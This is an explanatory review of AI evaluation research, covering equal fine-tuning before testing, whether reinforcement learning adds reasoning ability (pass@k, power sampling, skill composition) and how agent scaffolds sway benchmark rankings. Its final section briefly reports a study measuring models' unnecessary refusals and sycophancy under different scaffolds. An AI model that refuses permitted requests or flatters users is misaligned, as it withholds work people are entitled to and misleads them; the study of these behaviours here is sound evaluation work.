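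The same team used equal fine-tuning to track their own model during pretraining. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the base model's average score stayed near 61, which could have led them to stop training or change the recipe. After identical fine-tuning, saved versions from that period improved from 65.3 to 66.8. During a later plateau in the base model's score, the fine-tuned score rose from 70.5 to 72.9. The correlation between the rankings of saved versions before and after fine-tuning was 0.80 in the earlier stage, but only 0.44 in the later one.

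The lower correlation is weak evidence of a real reversal because the ten versions compared had base scores within 1.3 points of each other, the team fine-tuned each version only once, and it used different benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. Equal training doesn't always change the order. The finished model scored above two open models of similar size and below a slightly larger one, both before and after all four had identical fine-tuning.

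### Closed models and ordinary users

Train-before-test requires changing a model's weights, which some companies don't readily allow. The three main studies therefore cover only open models, with at most 70 billion parameters. Today's best closed models have had far more post-training, on a much wider range of tasks. A short course of extra training might add almost nothing to them, or it might damage skills they already have, and results from small base models can't settle which.

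Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed about 10,000 hours on H100 chips to fine-tune their models and 400 to test them. Wang and Heckel timed three approaches with a small model on GSM8K. Direct evaluation took 19 minutes, their own method took about two hours, and fine-tuning on a large set of maths problems took more than ten hours. Zhang and colleagues argue that testers could save money by using fewer benchmarks, because rankings carry over better from one benchmark to another after equal training. That is risky for close comparisons, because the rankings of models of similar size show low agreement across benchmarks.

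Equal training also hides how well each model performs as released, which most users care about. Someone using one of the newer models as released for school maths got about 19 more correct answers per hundred than with an older model of equal compute. Publishing scores from before and after the training would keep that information, and the difference between them is also useful. A model that scores 60 as released and 62 after training has probably already been trained on similar tasks or is close to its limit, while one that goes from 30 to 62 had an ability that direct evaluation missed.

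## Does post-training add ability or bring out what is already there?

Post-training can both add ability and bring out what is already there, and the balance seems to depend on how often the base model already succeeds. When small models train on familiar kinds of maths, reinforcement learning mostly makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. When a model has the parts of a skill but almost never combines them, reinforcement learning can teach it to do so. The 2026 results on agents and on much larger training runs look more like the second case, but there is little evidence at large scale.

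The dispute is mainly about reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and programming. One side holds that pretraining supplies the ability and later training makes the model use it more often. The other holds that trial and error can lead a model to new ways of solving problems. Both sides expect this training to raise the model's score on the first attempt, so researchers look at how it does when given many attempts.

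### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers don't know p, so they make n attempts, count the c successes, and use an estimator that *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) credits to Chen and colleagues (2021):

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those picks that contain only failures. Putting c/n into the simpler formula would give an estimate that is slightly too low on average. For a model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts, the figures are:

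| Attempts (k) | True chance of at least one success | Estimate from 10 successes in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 40.9% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its problems, so two models with the same first-attempt score can score very differently at higher k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) compares two models that both score 50% at k = 1. A model that solves every problem half the time reaches 99.9% at k = 10, while one that always solves the same half of the problems stays at 50%.

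### When the base model overtakes

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that post-training brings out existing ability. It compares models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models on maths, programming and questions about images. Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In one of the team's own training runs, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

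Two invented problems show how training can raise one figure and lower the other:

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model far better at problem A, perhaps by favouring an approach that never works on problem B. Most users would prefer the trained model, but with unlimited attempts it can solve fewer problems than it could before training.

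Yue and colleagues got a different result for distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled model scored higher than its base model at every k they tried. This fits Wang and Heckel's finding that a distilled model kept its lead after equal practice.

Extra attempts also give a model more chances to guess the right answer. *Beyond Pass@k* describes a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers, on which a base model reached a perfect score at 8,192 attempts. If the 30 answers were equally likely, random guessing would have a 97% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME24, a set of hard competition problems, it had one for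 5 of the 6 clear cases. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. Guessing probably doesn't explain the overtaking in these experiments, although it could in others that use thousands of attempts and short numerical answers.

A stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, counts a right answer only if the reasoning is right too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives its formula, which replaces c in the pass@k formula with the number of attempts where both the answer and the reasoning are right. In practice, another language model judges the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) found that the average difference between pass@k and CoT-pass@k shrank from 19.7 points to 4.1 from one generation of models to the next, so using the stricter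 measure now changes scores little. Raising the limit on answer length changed pass@64 by more than 50 points.

### Finishing in time

A length limit affects the comparison because answers that exceed it are cut off and count as wrong. A first-attempt score is therefore the share of answers the model finishes, multiplied by the share of finished answers that are right. Suppose a base model finishes half its answers and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 40%. If after training it finishes three quarters of its answers and still gets 80% of those right, it scores 60% without being any better at solving the problems.

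In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) applied this idea to 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using physics and maths problems. At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, whether a model finished its answer accounted for 82% of the changes in score. On the problems where training had helped most at the shorter limit, the trained models scored 68%. The base models scored 44% at that limit and 80% with a limit of about 64,000 tokens. Where the base models already had enough tokens to finish, the trained models were more often right when they finished.

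Little of the gain came from problems that the base models could not solve. Yang counted a problem as unsolved if a model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. Problems that only the trained model solved, minus those that only the base model solved, added at most 2.1 points on any test set. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and confirmed the result for just 3.5% of them. A model can fail eight times on a problem it is able to solve, so this method is prone to overstating new ability, which makes the small gain more convincing. But all 20 models had started from versions that could already reason at length, many of them after distillation, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add.

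### Matching trained models without training

If the base model already has the ability, a better way of choosing among its answers should bring that ability out without further training. Karan and Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) using power sampling, a method that favours complete answers the base model is already likely to give. It raises the probability of each answer to a power and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If three possible answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a power of 4 changes them to about 87%, 11% and 2%. Because no computer can list every possible answer, the method approximates these probabilities by repeatedly rewriting part of a draft and using a rule to accept or reject each change. Karan and Du report first-attempt scores about as good as those from reinforcement learning, and sometimes better.

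That result has not carried over to harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested power sampling on three small models. On MATH-500, it raised scores by 2 to 4 points but left them about 10 points below those of the trained versions. On 120 AIME competition problems, reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling did not consistently help on such problems, and the share of its answers that ended in repetition nearly doubled. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) approximated the target probabilities more closely, but power sampling still beat a simpler sampling method only when the base model already suited the task. Better sampling can therefore replace some training on problems the base model already handles well, but it doesn't account for the gains from training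 on hard ones.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues had the base model write most of each AIME answer and used the trained model's token only where the two models' top-ranked next tokens differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright", and just forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35% of the gain.

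The base model could evidently carry out most of the steps. But the one word in 25 that the trained model supplied may still have determined how the problem was solved. When the researchers kept the opening word but used the base model's own first choice at the other points of disagreement, they recovered only about half of the gain. Training had taught the model which words to choose at those points, and making better use of the base model's own preferences did not replace that training.

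### How rare can a success be?

It would be misleading to say that a model "can" solve a problem if it succeeds only once in a million attempts. Such a model would have a 0.1% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, and would need about 693,000 attempts for an even chance. Someone with an automatic checker and a large budget could search through that many answers, but without a checker they would have no practical way to tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

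A success that rare is also nearly useless for training, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs during training. With 16 attempts each time the problem comes up, the model would have to see it about 62,500 times to succeed once on average. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore asks whether successes are common enough to find in a feasible number of attempts, instead of whether their probability is above zero. The answer depends on the sampling settings and the number of attempts allowed, so a claim that the base model could already do something should state both.

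Greater reliability can also look like a new ability when a task has many steps. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time, and can't recover from a mistake, completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it completes the task about 12% of the time. The model hasn't learned any new kind of step, but for most practical purposes it can now do a task it couldn't do before.

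### Instruction tuning and the superficial alignment hypothesis

An older version of the dispute was about training models to follow instructions. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. As *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recounts, supporters pointed out that about 1,000 examples seemed enough to make a good assistant, and that fine-tuning mostly changed the probabilities of stylistic words. *Represented but misread* (2026) cites later evidence that performance keeps improving with more fine-tuning data, which the hypothesis does not predict.

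The superficial alignment hypothesis was hard to test because "superficial" had no agreed meaning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) suggests measuring the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a given score on a task. For maths, translation and instruction following, programs of a few kilobytes could adapt pretrained models to do well. But strong performance often required programs of megabytes or even gigabytes before post-training, and less than a kilobyte (about a paragraph of text) afterwards. Pretraining made that performance possible, but post-training contributed substantially by greatly reducing the extra information needed to reach it.

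Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, compared instruction-tuned models with their base models. They tuned 90 models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, and gave the base models solved examples in the prompt to show what each task required. The tuned and base models tended to do well and badly on the same tasks. On a group of tasks unlike those in the tuning data, the tuned models could not solve any task that the base models failed when given examples.

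A correlation like this can't show that tuning added nothing, because it would be perfect even if tuning raised every score equally. Bigoulaeva and colleagues avoid comparing the levels of the scores because the tuned models had seen far more examples. The result on unfamiliar tasks is better evidence, but it covers only a few tasks and models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They also tuned the models by training them to imitate example answers, so the study has little bearing on what reinforcement learning can do.

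### Building new skills from old ones

Liu and colleagues' ProRL (2025) is the usual counterexample to Yue's results. They trained for much longer than usual and reported that their model could solve some problems that the base model failed even with extensive sampling. Yang later examined ProRL v2, a successor, and found that at the length limit used in training, its whole gain on physics came from finishing answers within that limit. That weakens the case that longer training adds ability in physics, but it may still help elsewhere. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, not counting improvements in format. The same study took 29 problems that the model solved after shorter training but not before, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts.

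The result can reverse depending on the task. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths and tested it with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. As in Yue's study, pass@1024 usually fell, especially in maths. But on a puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

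Even a rise in the pass rate at 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) doesn't prove that the model has learned a new strategy. If the base model uses the right strategy once in 10,000 attempts, its pass@1024 is about 10%. Training that only raised that rate to one in 100 would bring pass@1024 to almost 100%. Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They also report that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. However, a sample of 16 answers has a 44% chance of missing a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time.

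Researchers can get closer to an answer by controlling what a model learns before reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Qu describes, taught models individual functions f and g, such as ways of transforming a string of letters, but withheld combinations such as f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine functions, and the skill transferred to new settings.

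In other experiments, knowing the parts was not always enough for a model to learn to combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve chains of three to five problems through reinforcement learning if their earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Models that had the same individual skills but had never seen a chain did not improve. Qu's experiments with three small models suggest why. Some of them could do every part reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, so reinforcement learning had no success to reward. A modest number of worked examples that combined the parts made complete solutions possible, and reinforcement learning then improved the models' performance considerably. Yuan's models may have started with just enough ability to combine functions, though the papers don't establish this.

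Once a model begins to combine skills, it can do so on problems well beyond its training examples. *Composition-RL* (2026) compared reinforcement learning on ordinary problems and on pairs of linked problems. On chains of three problems, which were in neither training set, training on pairs raised accuracy from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Inventing a different kind of method seems harder. *OMEGA* (2025), on maths, and *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), on programming, both found that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a qualitatively new approach.

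*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* varied pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning separately, using models with 100 million parameters and artificial arithmetic problems. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, which pretraining had covered, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt scores but never pass@128 (the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts). When the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model had mastered, pass@128 rose on harder problems, by as much as 42%. Reinforcement learning carried skills over to another type of story problem when simple examples of that type made up 1% of the pretraining data, but failed to when they made up 0.1% or less. With the same total computing power, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%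 on the hardest problems.

The clearest example of a model developing new procedures comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a model on an artificial language in which short strings of letters turn into single letters, then rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", for example, the model can reduce "bae" to "a" in two steps. During reinforcement learning, it began to make this reduction in one step, although no such shortcut had appeared in pretraining. It then discovered and reused many other shortcuts.

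The pretrained model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved them reliably within 16. But these problems were hard because the step-by-step solution did not fit within a 256-token limit, so the pretrained model might have solved some of them with a higher limit. Even so, the trained model's shortcuts were new procedures, built from steps the pretrained model could already do. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model simplifying logical circuits.

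### Agents and larger training runs

Yue and colleagues suggested that their results might not hold for agents working over many turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) supports this. Its trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts per task (k) grew, across three training algorithms and several model families. The tasks included a grid game and multi-turn programming. Part of the lead may come from greater reliability on each step, because small improvements multiply over a long task.

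Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and very little training by current standards. Cheng and colleagues' run processed 8,192 answers per step, or at most about 134 million tokens. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on a recent model, describes reinforcement-learning batches of 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, at least 20 times as many. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that MAI-Thinking-1, a model with a trillion parameters, kept improving throughout a long reinforcement-learning run. The company did not distil it from other developers' models, so it did not learn to reason by imitating them. But scores could rise just as steadily whether training adds ability or brings out what is already there.

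Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, started from Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, trained it further on code, and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. On tasks held back from training, both the average score and the best score from several attempts rose throughout the run. Yue's results suggest that the best score would flatten or fall.

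This is a good reason not to treat the base model's pass@k as an upper limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. It is weaker evidence of new kinds of reasoning, because Cursor followed a single run on one type of work, and both curves would also rise if a rare strategy became common. The amount that reinforcement learning adds also depends partly on pretraining. In a smaller experiment, Cursor gave copies of a 30-billion-parameter model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it.

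## How much of an agent's score belongs to the model and how much to the scaffold?

How much of an agent's score comes from the model and how much from the scaffold depends on which models are compared. When the models differ widely in ability, those differences account for most of the variation in scores. When they are closely matched, the scaffold can matter several times as much as the choice of model, and changing it can change which model ranks first. Some of the variation usually comes from how particular models and scaffolds work together, because a scaffold can help one model more than another.

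OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The adapted scaffold might add far less to a weaker model, so the 29.7-point gap can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

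The measured improvement between versions also depends on the scaffold. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra in the standard scaffold but hardly any higher in the adapted one, where GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard scaffold, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). That puts it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra there, but it doesn't show which model would do better if each had a scaffold built for it.

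### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is the branch of test theory that splits differences in scores among their sources and estimates how well a result would hold under other conditions. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on tests of people. An examiner who takes five marks off every pupil's essay lowers the scores but leaves the pupils in the same order, while one who likes long sentences moves some pupils up and others down. If the second examiner marks every essay, we can't tell good writers from writers of long sentences, however many essays each pupil writes.

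Hardy and colleagues apply the theory to AI agents, with models in the place of pupils and scaffolds in the place of examiners. If every model attempts an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models is

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA / n_a)

Here σ²_M is the variance between models' average scores over all tasks and scaffolds of the kind in the test. σ²_MA is the variance of the interaction between model and scaffold (the A stands for agent), which measures how far each pair's score departs from what the model and scaffold averages would predict. n_a is the number of scaffolds each model runs in. As before, reliability is the squared correlation between observed scores and averages over all the relevant conditions.

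Suppose σ²_M is 1 and σ²_MA is 0.5. With one scaffold, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67. With two, the interaction term halves and the reliability rises to 0.80. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, we can also work out how often the test would put two randomly chosen models in the wrong order:

| Scaffolds | Reliability with unlimited tasks | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
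|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 7% |

Real tests have a limited number of tasks, which adds two terms to the formula's denominator. The first is σ²_IM / n_i, where σ²_IM reflects models' strengths on particular tasks (I stands for item) and n_i is the number of tasks. The second is σ²_e / (n_i × n_a), which covers the remaining variance, including luck. Adding tasks shrinks both terms but doesn't change the interaction term, σ²_MA / n_a.

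The formula leaves out the average effect of each scaffold, σ²_A, because it shifts every model's score equally and doesn't change the ranking. It does matter when someone uses the score itself, for example to decide whether a model passes 50%. If σ²_A is also 0.5, the reliability of a score from one scaffold is 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.50, even with unlimited tasks. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks they checked.

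### Rankings of systems and rankings of models

Hardy and colleagues analysed 22 agent benchmarks, but their main figures come from the nine in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Princeton researchers run and make public. The results for those nine include 29,923 attempts at tasks by 54 models in 13 scaffolds, with the same model at different reasoning efforts counted separately. Reliability ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 when they ranked complete model–scaffold systems, but from 0.15 to 0.84 when they used the same results to rank the underlying models.

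Systems do so well because a good match between model and scaffold counts as a real advantage rather than an error when they are ranked, so only the choice of tasks and luck can distort their ranking.

Adding tasks would do little to make the model ranking more reliable. With an unlimited number of tasks, the largest gain would be on a test of airline customer service, where reliability would rise from 0.572 to 0.669. On Online-Mind2Web, which has agents carry out tasks on live websites, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

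Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree about the same models on the same tasks. The correlation was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web. Under the bell-curve assumption, two scaffolds would rank about 18% of model pairs in opposite orders on CORE-Bench Hard and 45% on Online-Mind2Web. Random ordering would give 50%.

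The low correlation for Online-Mind2Web, 0.151, is very uncertain. At that value, testers would need about 22 scaffolds to rank models on its tasks with a reliability of 0.8. But the data are compatible with correlations from 0.004 to 0.577, so the number needed could be anywhere from about three to about a thousand. Each benchmark had results from only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared on just one benchmark. These results are enough to show that the choice of scaffold can change a ranking, but not to measure the effect precisely.

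A good benchmark can still have low reliability if the models tested are close in ability, as many were here. This range restriction lowers reliability by making σ²_M small.

A model may solve different tasks in two scaffolds even when its average score is the same in both. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models. A developer whose work resembles only some of the tasks in a benchmark therefore learns little from the overall score.

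### Why studies disagree about which matters more

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* that the model affects an agent's score much more than the scaffold does. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each, and estimated the average effect of each model and scaffold after adjusting for benchmark difficulty. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst models differed by 0.451, which is 5.2 times the difference of 0.087 between the best and worst scaffolds.

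*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues almost the opposite for long tasks and closely matched models. Its evidence includes results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard on 50 software-repair tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of them with the SWE-agent scaffold and 34% with HAL Generalist. The same switch also lowered the score of GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort by 34 points, from 46% to 12%, and that of the smaller o4-mini by nearly 48 points.

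Both findings can be true, partly because the studies compared different kinds of scaffold. One compared SWE-agent, a specialist tool for repairing software, with HAL Generalist, which has to work on almost any kind of task. Shi and colleagues compared Terminus-2, a general command-line scaffold, with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, which their companies have put a great deal of effort into. Scaffolds that all work reasonably well will produce a smaller spread in scores.

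The choice of models matters just as much. Shi and colleagues tested models ranging from GPT-5-nano, which is small and cheap, to Claude Opus 4.6, which was among the best available. They also tested eight models but only four scaffolds, and a larger sample tends to span a wider range. Eight draws from a bell curve span about 2.8 standard deviations on average, while four span about 2.1. Adjusting for this reduces the ratio from 5.2 to about 3.8, which still favours the model.

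Averaging can also hide large effects. Suppose a scaffold raises scores by 20 points on programming tasks and lowers them by 20 points on web tasks. Its average effect over equal numbers of both would be zero, though anyone using it for programming would notice a big difference. The figure from Shi and colleagues is an average over 54 benchmarks, while the 34-point gaps come from a single benchmark.

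The 34-point gaps are mostly an average effect of the scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 lost the same number of points, so Sonnet was 22 points ahead in both scaffolds. Only the roughly 14 extra points that o4-mini lost suggest an interaction. A scaffold can therefore change scores a lot without changing which model is better. Shi and colleagues provide little evidence about the reverse case, in which average effects are small but the order of models changes. They ran each model only in Terminus-2 and in its own maker's scaffold, so they never tried a Claude model in Codex, for example, and they estimated only average effects.

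### Three equal models in three unequal scaffolds

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* also reports an experiment that can detect changes of order. It took three models that a public leaderboard rated about equal and ran each of them in three scaffolds on 100 software-repair tasks, twice. The minimal scaffold never retried a failed command or shortened the record of earlier steps. The improved one did both, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state after a mistake. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

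| | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Each model comes first in one of the three scaffolds. The scaffold's average effect accounts for about 88% of the variance in the table, and the model's for about 3%. The rest is the interaction between model and scaffold, which here includes luck. The three models' overall averages are 58.2, 59.0 and 57.2, a smaller difference than we would expect from the interaction and luck alone. This experiment therefore gives no reason to think any of the three models is better than the others.

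Some of the changes in the models' order may be due to chance. The order changes in six of the nine possible comparisons of two models across two scaffolds. But Kimi leads GPT-5.4 in the improved scaffold, and GLM leads Kimi in the minimal one, by only half a point each, which is one success in 200 attempts. If both leads were reversed, the order would change in four comparisons instead of six.

The experiment was almost certain to find a large share for the scaffold, because it tested nearly equal models with one good scaffold and one deliberately poor one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* limits its claim to models of comparable ability and says that its ratio is not universal. The point is important within those limits, because people choosing between leading models are usually comparing models of similar ability.

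Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, made nearly the opposite choices. They tested scientific agents built on three models of widely differing ability, using problems such as working out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements. Both scaffolds were simple loops that let the model call tools and read the results. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict success. The AI model's reasoning ability, which they measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, while the scaffold accounted for 1.5%.

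Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot repair the agents' poor scientific reasoning. Two similar scaffolds are weak evidence for such a broad claim, but they also gave agents much stronger help: the opening steps of an earlier successful attempt at the same problem. One or two steps improved results on routine work such as training a prediction model. On problems where the agent had to form and test hypotheses, performance improved only when it received almost the whole solution.

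### A fully crossed experiment in medicine

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran every one of five models in every one of five scaffolds, which allows a cleaner division. Their 107 tasks covered clinical calculations, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data, and hospital administration in a web browser. They repeated everything three times, making 8,025 attempts in all. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the variance in scores divided as follows:

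| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 58% |
| Scaffold | 12% |
| Interaction of model and scaffold | 12% |
| Differences between repeated runs | 18% |

If we convert these shares into the variances that Hardy and colleagues' formula needs, and allow for luck, the interaction variance is roughly 0.14 times the variance between models. A ranking from one scaffold would then have a reliability of about 0.88. The conversion is crude because it averages over four very different kinds of task. In the data-processing tasks, for example, agents rarely succeeded, and differences between repeated runs accounted for 40% of the variance, more than differences between models did.

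The effect of a scaffold depends on the model, which is easiest to see in the browser tasks. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B completed 26% of them in Claude Code and none in Codex, while Google's Gemma 4 completed about 10% in each. No scaffold was best for every model, and the best scaffold was clearly ahead of the runner-up in only 2 of 20 combinations of model and task type.

The outcome also depended on which models were compared. With all five, changing the model moved scores more than changing the scaffold on every kind of task. With only the three models in the main results, the scaffold mattered more for finding facts in patient histories, by a factor of 1.45.

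That factor, which *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* recommends, is the variance from changing the scaffold around a fixed model divided by the variance from changing the model in a fixed scaffold. Wang and colleagues prove that the interaction between model and scaffold adds the same amount to both variances, so the ratio can show which average effect is larger but not how far a ranking depends on the scaffold. In the experiment with three equal models, the ratio was 7.8, and it would still have been well above 1 if the models had kept the same order in every scaffold.

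Much of the scaffolds' effect on scores came from whether an attempt produced an answer at all. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, the share of attempts that ended with an answer differed between scaffolds by as much as 54 percentage points for the same model. On questions that a model answered in every scaffold, average scores usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. One scaffold, ZeroClaw, ran out of time on 50 of 96 calculation attempts with Qwen3.6, so its low score is weak evidence of whether Qwen3.6 can do clinical calculations.

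Wang and colleagues also built a simple scaffold with parts they could switch off one at a time. Without the part that keeps a written plan in view, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on browser tasks fell from 18% to almost zero, but Qwen3.6's did not change. Without the part that summarises old steps, both models did much worse because the record of their work outgrew the space available. A component can therefore be essential for one model and useless for another, which is one way that models and scaffolds interact.

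### Do better models gain less from a scaffold?

Newer models usually gain less from elaborate scaffolds, at least in software repair. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such scaffolds with mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model little more than a command line. On the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, the OpenHands scaffold added 13.6 points to the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 to that of its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. OpenHands also multiplied the older model's odds of success by about 1.8 and the newer one's by about 1.3, so the difference isn't just because the newer model had less room to improve.

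Hu and colleagues then ran their own tests with five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. As the Qwen models improved, the advantage of an elaborate scaffold called OpenCode over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points to 2.7. This change amounts to only ten tasks, so on its own it would be weak evidence. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode did little for the oldest, helped the middle ones more, and made almost no difference to the newest, which scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% without. Perhaps the oldest model was too weak to use the extra tools and the newest no longer needed them.

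The trend reversed on two benchmarks of less familiar work, where OpenCode helped mainly the stronger models. Agents must recreate a whole program from scratch in ProgramBench and complete open-ended tasks involving existing code in GitTaskBench. The best Qwen model gained 8.8 points from OpenCode on ProgramBench, compared with 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro.

Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models specifically on software repair, which would make them less dependent on a scaffold there. If so, the gains from scaffolds on SWE-bench are shrinking partly because of task-specific tuning, and not only because of greater general ability. Assuming that scaffolds will stop mattering as models improve would be risky, particularly when estimating what future scaffolds might add to a dangerous capability.

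The same component can also help on one kind of task and hurt on another. Shortening the record of earlier steps lowered scores on ProgramBench by about 4 to 5 points, probably because the agents lost details of the program they were copying. In Wang and colleagues' browser tasks, removing a similar feature lowered scores drastically.

### Safety scores in different scaffolds

A scaffold can also change how safe a model appears. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance, and the scaffold explained only 0.5%.

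Scaffolds can account for only 0.5% of the variance in individual answers and still have an effect that would matter to users. One scaffold lowered the rate of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14, while the other two each lowered it by only 0.8 points. The share of variance is small because each answer counts as either safe or unsafe, so most of the variance is between individual answers. If about three quarters of answers are safe, the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. Effects of 0, −0.8, −0.8 and −7.3 points have a variance of about 0.0009, which is roughly 0.5% of that total.

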